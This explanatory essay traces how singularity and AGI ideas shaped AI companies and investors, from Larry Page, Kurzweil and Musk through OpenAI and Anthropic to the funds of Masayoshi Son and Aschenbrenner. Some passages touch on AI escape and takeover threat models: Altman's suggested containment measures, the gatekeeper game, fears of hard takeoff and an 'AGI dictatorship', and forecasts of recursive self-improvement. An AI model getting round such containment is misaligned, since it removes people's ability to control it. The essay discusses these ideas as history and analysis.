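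The paper also contains an engineering argument. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for AGI because it is supposed to do everything. This argument does not depend on the paper's claims about eugenics or on whether the people building AGI were influenced by transhumanism.

Brennan agrees that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley often leave unstated, much as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to other stars.

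But Torres groups together people who disagree, and Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, might worry about AI and have no interest in living for ever. In an article that DAIR quotes, Torres answers that effective altruists and the advocates of faster AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the distant future, but a government deciding whether to license AI training this year would get opposite advice from Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

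Torres's main worry is that longtermism, by counting trillions of future people as much as those now alive, could make almost any present harm seem justified. Brennan replies that those who fear AI generally expect it soon and don't think the risk is tiny, so they don't need to appeal to future people. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. On this view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly on a factual question, how dangerous AI is. Brennan's reply addresses the case for working on AI safety, but not Torres's question of what longtermists would be willing to do to other people for the sake of the future.

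Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs, but maintain that the beliefs drive the race to build it. If the beliefs do drive the race, organisations with no ties to the seven movements or their donors should show less interest in AGI. If such organisations, in China for example, pursue it just as eagerly, profit and national rivalry would explain the race better. Testing the charge of discriminatory attitudes requires a different comparison. Quotations from leading figures can show what those individuals said, but only a comparison with similar engineers outside the movements could show that the attitudes are unusually common within them.

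### Forecasts that raise money

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts "deep hype". Ordinary technology hype usually fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype lasts much longer because it rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, which nobody can check now. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the excitement going, with examples from AI leaders and their critics.

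| What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|
| What AGI is | Most papers about AGI do not define "general" |
| What it will do | Hassabis says it could cure terrible diseases and find new energy sources |
| When it will arrive | In 2011, Legg gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2028 |
| What it is worth | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that generates at least $100 billion in profits |
| Who should govern it | Altman warned the US Senate about it, while another of his ventures promised a basis for "shared governance" |
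| How it will affect the economy | Altman expects the price of many goods to fall dramatically |
| How it will affect relations between countries | Analysts at RAND, a think tank, compared it to nuclear technology |
| Whether people will survive it | Goertzel expects people to upload their minds, and Yudkowsky fears extinction |
| What people ought to do | Andreessen calls the deaths that slower AI would fail to prevent "a form of murder" |

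Vagueness helps a company because it makes failure hard to recognise. A new form of insulin has failed if it does not control blood sugar, but a company that promises AGI can change the application, the definition or the date. This vagueness suits venture capitalists, who are looking for enormous growth. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, then the largest funding round by any private technology startup. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that warnings of catastrophe help the companies by making their leaders look like guardians of humanity and drawing attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and lost jobs.

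The paper is a work of theory that interprets a selection of public statements and gives no rule for choosing them. The statements show that AI leaders have made extravagant promises, but not how typical those promises are or whether they led investors to put in money. The paper also gets the order of two events wrong. It places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but by its own dates the letter came nearly eight weeks before.

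A bigger difficulty is that many of the forecasts can be checked. Legg's date is 2028, and Hassabis has said that AGI will begin to happen in 2030. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days from then is December 2032. OpenAI's accountants could check the $100 billion figure. These dates are distant by stock market standards, but they are not in an indefinite future.

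Investors may also have been responding to results. Belsunces Gonçalves cites OpenAI's 2020 finding that larger models perform better, and the success of ChatGPT, as making a fiction more believable. Both would also have given a cautious investor an ordinary reason to buy shares. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that belief in AGI often continues without tangible progress, but AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, which is tangible progress whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

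Timing is another problem for this explanation. According to the paper, AGI became a mainstream idea only in 2018, when OpenAI made it part of its official mission. By then, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been promoting the idea of an intelligence explosion for nearly two decades, mostly on small budgets, so joining them was a poor way to make money. Hype therefore explains the recent boom better than it explains how the idea first reached Thiel and Tallinn.

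Comparing the dates of investments with those of forecasts and measured results could test the explanation. If investors put in more money after bold forecasts alone, that would support it. If they did so only after models improved or revenue grew, the explanation would be wrong about investment, even if the forecasts still influenced politicians.

### How a forecast could fulfil itself

Fisher and Severini also study confident predictions, but they allow that such predictions might help produce the technology. They read a century of writing about technological change and sort the writers into two camps. "Transformationalists" think AGI is coming and will remake society. Vinge and Kurzweil consider this inevitable, while Nick Bostrom considers it only likely. "Skeptics" doubt the forecasts, and the strongest skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

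They argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can forecast, and whether innovation will speed up. On the last question, they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, or obstacles to progress. Progress accelerates towards a singularity if innovations grow faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do.

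Fisher and Severini think such questions may never be fully answerable, but their sources include relevant measurements. Economists have estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the world has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep progress steady. Whether AI can increase research effort faster than that is an open question, but people can collect evidence on it.

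The paper also describes how an assumption can spread after people lose track of its source. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, who expected human-level AI by the middle of the century. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and only 31 per cent of the people contacted for the more recent survey replied. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents already thought like Kurzweil, and that the surveys therefore presented his assumptions as expert opinion. They show that the sample may have been biased, but not why the respondents answered as they did.

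Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would make a ban on superhuman AI futile. Fisher and Severini warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. If two companies would both prefer to wait, but each is sure that the other will build AGI, each starts building to avoid coming second and takes the other's work as proof that it was right.

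This account would lose much of its force if companies that thought AGI was doubtful or distant still spent as much on AI, simply because each new model earned more than it cost. Belief can fund data centres but cannot make a method work, so the account would also be in trouble if firm believers spent huge sums and made no progress.

Fisher and Severini say they do not aim to discredit the transformationalists, and they criticise the other side too. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth normally follows an S-curve. In 2005, he fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States, internet use has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising.

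### Promoters who want the product banned

People who sell a product do not usually say that it will kill their customers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, have called for a worldwide, indefinite ban on the most advanced AI research, which would end the investments that the hype is supposed to attract. Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent and Soares above 95 per cent.

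Science writer Adam Becker thinks even sincere warnings of destruction help the industry and strengthen the enthusiasm they are meant to counter. In an article quoted by Religion News Service, he writes that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict that superintelligence will solve every problem. According to Lawfare, Becker's book treats Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the creators of a loosely shared vision behind many AI leaders' hopes.

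Becker's claim is about the effect of the warnings, so Yudkowsky's sincerity does not refute it. At least one case supports the claim, since Musk bought shares in DeepMind soon after Hassabis warned him about superintelligent machines. But an executive who warns about AI while building it gains a reputation for responsibility and perhaps a say in the rules, which Yudkowsky does not. If the warnings led governments to stop large training runs, Becker would be wrong about whose interests they serve. Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and counts promises, warnings, calls for regulation and attacks on regulation as parts of the same hype, so nothing anyone says about AGI could be evidence against the theory.

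## Did these groups change what AI companies did?

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The compliment was awkward because Yudkowsky had by then concluded that humanity would not make AGI safe in time.

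If Altman was right, the forums, donors and summits helped start the leading AI companies and set their aims. The opposing view is that better algorithms, more data and faster chips made AI valuable in the 2010s, and that similar companies would have appeared even if nobody had heard of an intelligence explosion.

Four kinds of evidence can help to decide between these answers:

- what founders said about their reasons, especially in private and at the time
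- whether a company took up AI before or after its leaders met these groups
- who paid for the early work, and whether anyone else would have
- what companies without such ties did in the same years.

### Larry Page's early interest

Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted to build AI before most of these organisations existed. In an October 2000 interview, he called AI "the ultimate version of Google" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search*). He reasoned that a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, and that a machine that could do that would be intelligent. In May 2002, he told a Stanford audience that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete" (O’Reilly, *Google Speaks*).

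The Singularity Institute was three months old at the time of the first interview, and Singularity University was founded eight years later. Page also had a source in his own family, since his father had taught computer science and AI at Michigan State University.

Page may still have learned something from Kurzweil's books. Modha (2007), in *Google and AI*, reports a lecture in which Page argued that human DNA comes to about 600 megabytes when compressed, so the brain's algorithms are "probably not that complicated". Kurzweil had used the size of the genome in the same way in 2001, but his compressed figure was at most 100 megabytes, so Page did not simply copy the calculation. Page concluded that AI would come mostly from large amounts of computation, which Google was already buying for its search engine, whereas Kurzweil wanted to scan the brain to find its algorithms. Page said some people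 at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale.

The money also went from Google to Singularity University, so the school depended on Google much more than Google depended on it.

### Kurzweil at Google

When Kurzweil met Page in July 2012, he wanted to discuss his next book, *How to Create a Mind*, which Page had read in draft, and to start a company based on its ideas, according to MIT Technology Review. Page told him that an independent company would struggle to get enough data and computing power, and suggested that he join Google. The two men had been talking about AI for years and had worked together on special projects, according to insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014). The news of his hiring came out in December, and Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012) reported that he would work on machine learning and language processing.

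Page evidently thought highly of Kurzweil, but Google had already turned to deep learning. Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and Greg Corrado had started its research team Google Brain in 2011, and in June 2012 the team demonstrated a neural network with more than a billion connections. After the team showed it unlabelled images from 10 million YouTube videos, one of its artificial neurons came to respond to cats. The system sorted pictures into 22,000 categories with 16 per cent accuracy, much better than the best earlier methods. Dean's team had also cut the errors in Android's speech recognition by up to a quarter. MIT Technology Review lists this progress among Kurzweil's reasons for joining Google, so the company's work on deep learning helped attract him rather than resulting from his influence.

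Kurzweil said his job was to give computers enough understanding of language to do useful things. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) describes one result, a new version of the Google feature that suggests short answers to e-mails. The original version already produced about 12 per cent of the replies people sent from Google's Inbox app on their phones, but it read each message and composed an answer word by word, which took a lot of computing power. Kurzweil's team turned the whole message and each possible reply into lists of numbers, then picked the replies whose numbers best fitted the message's. They arranged the network in layers, following Kurzweil's theory that the brain recognises patterns in a hierarchy. The new version needed less computing power and made more usable suggestions.

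The World Economic Forum's *Google’s new AI scans thousands of books to answer your questions* (2018) describes another of the team's products, Talk to Books, which answered a question with a sentence from a book. Google Research's *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris* also describes a word game and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which lets other programs compare the meanings of sentences. The Association for Computational Linguistics' page *Ray Kurzweil* lists him last of the 12 authors of a 2020 paper on a multilingual version of the encoder.

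These were useful pieces of engineering, but none changed the direction of Google's research. One version of the Universal Sentence Encoder used the transformer, a network design that other Google researchers had published the year before. Kurzweil's work at Google is poor evidence for Pueyo's 2018 claim that Kurzweil was leading "a confluence of major corporations" towards radical social change.

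### *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) shares much of its argument with Yudkowsky's essays. Bostrom was an Oxford professor and a university press published the book, which made the argument easier for an executive to cite. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates also recommended it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) calls the book a "dense meditation" but notes that it became a *New York Times* best-seller.

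Musk was worried about superintelligent machines before Bostrom's book came out. Hassabis had warned him about two years earlier, and Musk had bought shares in DeepMind as a result. The book probably strengthened his concern and gave him something to recommend to other people.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn had helped found the year before, held a private conference in Puerto Rico. AI researchers from universities and companies met there with people who feared superintelligence, and Musk took part. Thousands of people signed an open letter that followed, which called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Later that month, Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, nearly a hundred times what Thiel was known to have given the Singularity Institute by 2009.

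The Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million that summer to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Most of the money went to university researchers, who could now work on AI safety without joining a small nonprofit in Berkeley. The groups' influence on these grants is easy to trace. The subject came largely from the Singularity Institute's literature, one of that institute's main donors helped found the organisation that held the meeting, and very few other donors were paying for the work. But the grants paid for academic papers and did not commit any company to do anything.

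### How OpenAI began

Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, when he wrote two blog posts about AI in early 2015. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He drew on both traditions. He described progress as a "double exponential", which is Kurzweil's model. He also called recursive self-improvement a powerful force that made it hard to say whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred. Like Yudkowsky, he argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

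In his second post, Altman asked governments to regulate AI development. He suggested that beyond a certain point, developers might have to keep their systems off the internet and have a person approve each step of any self-improvement. He doubted that these measures would prevent more than accidents, and referred readers to experiments like the gatekeeper game that Yudkowsky had first played in 2002. Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei. The others included Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI.

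This is some of the best evidence that the institute's ideas influenced an AI company. Altman published it months before OpenAI existed, so he had no AI company to promote, and he named the people he had consulted.

OpenAI's founding e-mails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, show how Altman acted on these ideas. On 25 May 2015, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", according to the Tech Emails archive of trial exhibits. A month later, he proposed that the project's mission should be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to this and to Altman's proposal that five people govern the project: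 the two of them, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was already funding Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky had resolved in 2002 not to build a self-improving AI until he knew it was safe. Altman accepted much of the same argument about the danger but concluded that he should try to build advanced AI, because he was sure that others would do so anyway.

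The founders also feared that DeepMind could use AI to rule the world. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and its co-founder Greg Brockman later told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". This fear makes sense only if they accepted Yudkowsky's view that one project could plausibly get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, which Hanson had disputed in 2008.

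Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, an argument from the forums reached its founders directly. OpenAI had said it would spread AI as widely as possible, and Altman said in an interview that many AIs would be able to contain the occasional bad actor. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes that interview. The post first appeared on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the rationalist community, and was also published by the Future of Life Institute. It accepts that sharing might work if AI improves slowly, because many groups would then have systems of similar strength. But it argues that sharing would be dangerous in a "hard takeoff", where an AI goes from animal to superhuman ability very quickly, because the first person to run the program carelessly could cause a catastrophe.

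On 2 January 2016, someone sent Musk a link to the post, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI did become less open, but safety was not the only reason. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety for keeping details about the model secret. Competition would have been a reason for secrecy even if the company had no interest in hard takeoffs.

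### What the lawsuit added

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his testimony: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk said Page had called him this after he told Page he was worried about AI. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk recalled asking himself what the opposite of Google would be and deciding it was an open-source nonprofit.

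Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told" story. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel to 2013, while the *New York Times* history by Metz and colleagues places it at a party in July 2015. If the July date is right, the quarrel came about two months after Altman proposed the project to Musk, so it can't have prompted his proposal. The insult might still explain why Musk put so much money into the project, and the e-mails confirm that he and Altman both wanted an alternative to Google.

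Musk also had a reason to present the founding as a moral mission, since he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Musk argued that people who wanted to make money from AI should not control it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and the mother of four of Musk's children, did not corroborate his account of the founding commitments.

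After deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the judge had made clear she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, and Musk said he would appeal. The e-mails of 2015 and 2016 are therefore better evidence of the founders' motives than their testimony ten years later.

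OpenAI announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, partly because Musk thought that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. It received far less. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million, at most a third of the total, and other donors gave more than $90 million. The other donors included Open Philanthropy, which gave $30 million and was also funding MIRI. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, about seven times the total donations.

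Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital is a key force behind the promotion of AGI. That explanation fits the period after 2019 much better than the years before it. A donor to a nonprofit cannot expect a financial return, and Musk's and Open Philanthropy's fear of dangerous AI explains their gifts better than hope of profit does.

Altman's 2023 tribute to Yudkowsky should be read with some caution, because he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI, which was probably a tease. Other evidence confirms that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel and that Altman knew Yudkowsky's arguments by early 2015. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI is harder to support. In his proposals to Musk in May and June 2015, Altman mentioned Google but not Yudkowsky, and he could have got the essential argument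 from Bostrom's book.

### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million from investors including Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist whose foundation also funded AI safety, led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. His companies put in about $500 million, roughly 70 per cent of everything Anthropic had raised by then.

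Few ordinary investors were making investments this large. Cohere, another language-model company, whose founders included one of the transformer's inventors, raised $40 million from conventional venture capitalists in September 2021. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's most impressive model, and could surely have raised money elsewhere. But Cohere's experience suggests they would have started with less, from investors who cared more about early sales. Large companies soon took over the funding. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, almost six times as much as Anthropic's first two rounds combined.

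Amodei had known the Singularity Institute's arguments for a decade, having joined Karnofsky's call with its staff in 2011, but he has avoided their proponents' style. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he complains that the few people who discuss radical AI futures often sound like science fiction when they describe uploaded minds and space travel, and that this puts most readers off. He also learned much of his trade at Google and the Chinese search company Baidu, which had their own reasons to train large networks.

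### Companies without such ties

The breakthrough that started the deep-learning boom did not depend on Yudkowsky or Kurzweil. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a contest to identify objects in photographs. Each program was allowed five guesses per picture, and theirs missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. They trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The basic method was decades old, but the team had 1.2 million labelled pictures and much faster chips. Dileep George, who co-founded an AI start-up, told MIT Technology Review that at least 80 per cent of recent advances came from more computing power.

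Businesses responded at once. When the three researchers auctioned their services that December, Baidu was the last company bidding against Google. Facebook opened an AI laboratory the next year under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the idea of a runaway superintelligence. Baidu hired Andrew Ng in 2014, and Ng later compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. These companies wanted better speech recognition, translation, photo tagging and advertising. Facebook had some connection to these groups because Thiel sat on its board, but it had plenty of commercial reasons to open a laboratory.

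In 2017, eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published the transformer, the design behind later large language models. They were working on translation. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, which left much of a modern chip idle. The transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so it makes full use of the chip. The researchers trained their best model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

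| Laboratory | Started | Early money | Tie to the Singularity Institute's circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Founders Fund | Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel |
| Google Brain | 2011 | Google | None known among its founders |
| Facebook AI Research | 2013 | Facebook | None known among its leaders |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Musk and other donors | Altman consulted the head of MIRI that year |
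| Anthropic | 2021 | Tallinn, then Bankman-Fried | Tallinn was a long-standing donor |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | None known |

The groups therefore don't deserve credit for the main methods. But the companies with ties to them do stand out in their stated aims. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set out to build extremely capable general AI and talked about its dangers from the start. Facebook's parent company, by contrast, made AGI a public goal only in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

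DeepSeek seems a useful comparison because it says its goal is AGI and has no known connection with Yudkowsky or his donors. In January 2025, it released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one in mathematics and programming. But DeepSeek started after ChatGPT had shown what language models could do and how much people wanted them. Its example is therefore good evidence that a company can pursue AGI now without LessWrong's influence, but weak evidence that one would have done so in 2015.

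### What would have happened anyway

OpenAI clearly affected when Google released its products. Google had wanted AI since 2000 and had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not offer it to the public. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google "scrambled" for months, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's word, to bring out a rival, and announced Bard in February 2023. That April, it merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis, who had reached his first major investor through Yudkowsky, in charge.

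It is much harder to say whether the groups brought powerful AI forward by months or by years. Believers will pay for an experiment before it makes commercial sense, but falling costs let everybody else catch up. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and a believer will spend eight times as much on an experiment as a cautious company will. The cautious company has to wait for the price to halve three times, so the believer runs the experiment six years earlier. If the computing needed for the experiment also halves every year because algorithms improve, the total cost halves every eight months and the believer's lead shrinks to two years. Nobody has measured how much more the believers were willing to spend, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that the groups changed the date by a particular amount, or that they made no difference.

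The groups' effect on who worked at these companies, and on what, is easier to document. Paul Christiano, who had spent a week working on a mathematical problem with Yudkowsky in 2012, joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on safety. That June, he, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. One neural network was trained to predict their choices, and another was trained to score well by those predictions. About 900 choices were enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which a programmer would struggle to write a scoring rule.

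The researchers wanted to give machines goals that people cannot easily write down, a very small version of the problem Yudkowsky had called Friendly AI. OpenAI later used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, and OpenAI then used the same method to train ChatGPT. People who had come to AI partly out of fear of it therefore helped to produce the method that made chatbots popular. Some company would probably have developed something similar without them, because other researchers had already taught programs from human feedback and customers want software that does what they ask.

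## What investors and executives believed

Some business leaders who talk about the singularity expect AI to improve itself without limit. Others mean that technology is changing so fast that companies must adapt or fail, which is roughly what Singularity University taught. Still others use the word mainly to attract money or staff. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that an ambiguous promise is useful for this, because different investors can commit to different versions of it.

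The right test of belief in the singularity depends on what a person means by the word. People who expect runaway self-improvement should be able to explain how it would happen, and those who expect rapid change should be able to give a date, since a forecast without one can't guide a budget. Spending that would make sense only if the claim were true suggests that the word is more than a sales pitch. Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute are an example, because he could expect no financial return from them. Buying shares in a chip-maker is not good evidence of belief, because the shares can rise for ordinary reasons, but it doesn't prove disbelief either, since a believer may still prefer investments that pay off whether or not the claim is true.

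Few business leaders pass all three tests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an AI hedge fund, comes closest. Most chief executives seem to expect AI to change their companies but are unsure how soon it will be profitable. The bond market shows little sign that savers expect either explosive growth or extinction.

### Masayoshi Son and the Vision Fund

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, called the singularity "inevitable" in 2016, according to Fortune (2017). SoftBank bought the British chip designer ARM that year. In October it signed a preliminary agreement with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund to create what became the Vision Fund. ZME Science reports that Saudi Arabia planned to put in $45 billion over five years and SoftBank $25 billion, toward a target of $100 billion.

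At a trade fair in February 2017, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said that the singularity would arrive within 30 years, or by about 2047, close to Kurzweil's date of 2045. The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017) quotes him as saying that he believed it was coming and "that's why I'm in a hurry — to aggregate the cash, to invest". He expected chips with the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000, and superintelligent robots that would fly, swim or walk on a hundred legs. Futurism's *SoftBank Is Investing in a Microchip to Make the Singularity a Reality* reports that he compared the singularity to fire, which is dangerous if people misuse it. These remarks describe what AI would be like, but not a process by which it would improve itself.

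Son told Bloomberg TV that the Vision Fund was a single bet on the singularity, meaning the moment when AI becomes smarter than the human brain, according to Roland Berger's *SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son*. The fund's investments looked much less like a single bet. Son led a $164 million investment in Mapbox, which supplies maps to other companies' apps, according to Benner (2017), *Masayoshi Son’s Grand Plan for SoftBank’s $100 Billion Vision Fund*. He also backed Plenty, a farming company, and told its chief executive that computers were bringing the biggest revolution in agriculture since the plough. Both companies could succeed without superintelligence. Kaufman (2017), in *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son Reveals His Plan for Vision Fund*, says the fund aimed to prepare for the changes AI would bring to work and medicine, which is the second meaning of the singularity.

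In fairness to Son, an investor who wanted to buy a company building AGI in 2017 had few options, because Google already owned DeepMind and OpenAI was a nonprofit.

The results were poor for several years. Fortune (2024) reports that the Vision Fund lost $27 billion in the year to March 2022, then a record, as the threat of higher interest rates pushed down technology shares. Son had also lost billions on WeWork, which rents out shared offices. These losses are evidence about the companies he chose and the prices he paid, but have almost no bearing on a forecast for 2047. Kurzweil had warned that investors could not use accelerating returns to predict which company would win.

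By June 2024, Son was saying he was born to create artificial superintelligence. SoftBank then led OpenAI's record funding round of April 2025. This spending is stronger evidence of belief, because so high a price for a company that was losing money suggests that SoftBank expected its AI to become far more capable. But an investor could also have justified the price by expecting ChatGPT to become as profitable as a search engine.

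### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. A few weeks later he published a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness", which gave a mechanism and a date for an intelligence explosion.

He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms made each unit of computing about three times as effective each year, so training became roughly ten times as effective every year. He thought this trend made AGI plausible by 2027. He expected that companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it as AI researchers, which might compress a decade of progress in algorithms, roughly a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, into a year or less.

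The weak point is that researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and a hundred million automated researchers would have to share the existing ones. Aschenbrenner recognised this bottleneck but expected automated researchers to use the computers much more efficiently.

He started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the end of 2024 with about $225 million. His partner was Carl Shulman, who had played the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game in 2005. The backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) gives the fund's history in detail, including most of these returns:

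| Period | Return |
|---|---|
| 2025 | +193% |
| January to June 2026 | +439% |
| July 2026 | −67% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% |

An investor who put in $100 at the start of 2025 would have had almost $1,600 by the end of June 2026 and about $550 three months later. Someone who invested at the end of June would have lost nearly two-thirds of the money in those three months.

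The fund had bought about four dollars' worth of shares for every dollar of its own capital, so a 17 per cent fall in the shares would wipe out about two-thirds of the capital, and a 25 per cent fall would wipe out all of it. Makers of memory chips accounted for more than half of the fund's major listed holdings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*. One of them, Sandisk, fell by more than half between its peak in June and its low in July. The fund's banks demanded more collateral, and on 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the listed shares in a single block. Those shares rose by 20 per cent or more that day. The fund's assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion, mostly stakes in private companies.

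Neither the gains nor the crash is strong evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. Memory chips sell well when companies build data centres, and companies can keep building them for years without AI ever redesigning itself.

Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) describes the fund's latest regulatory filing, made on 16 November 2026. On 30 September, the fund held about $533 million of listed shares, including $441 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. It also held call options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, on about $1 billion of shares in Sandisk, the data-centre company Nebius, the power supplier Bloom Energy and a fund of memory-chip companies.

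All of these holdings then fell, according to a CNBC analysis reported in NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026). SharonAI lost 58 per cent in October and another 11 per cent by mid-November. The filing doesn't show whether the fund kept its stake, but if it did, the stake would have fallen to about $165 million.

Aschenbrenner has become bolder about AI since the crash. He wrote in a letter to investors dated 24 November that recursive self-improvement was beginning. He expected "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless governments banned AI, and thought 2027 might be the last year to feel fairly normal, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*.

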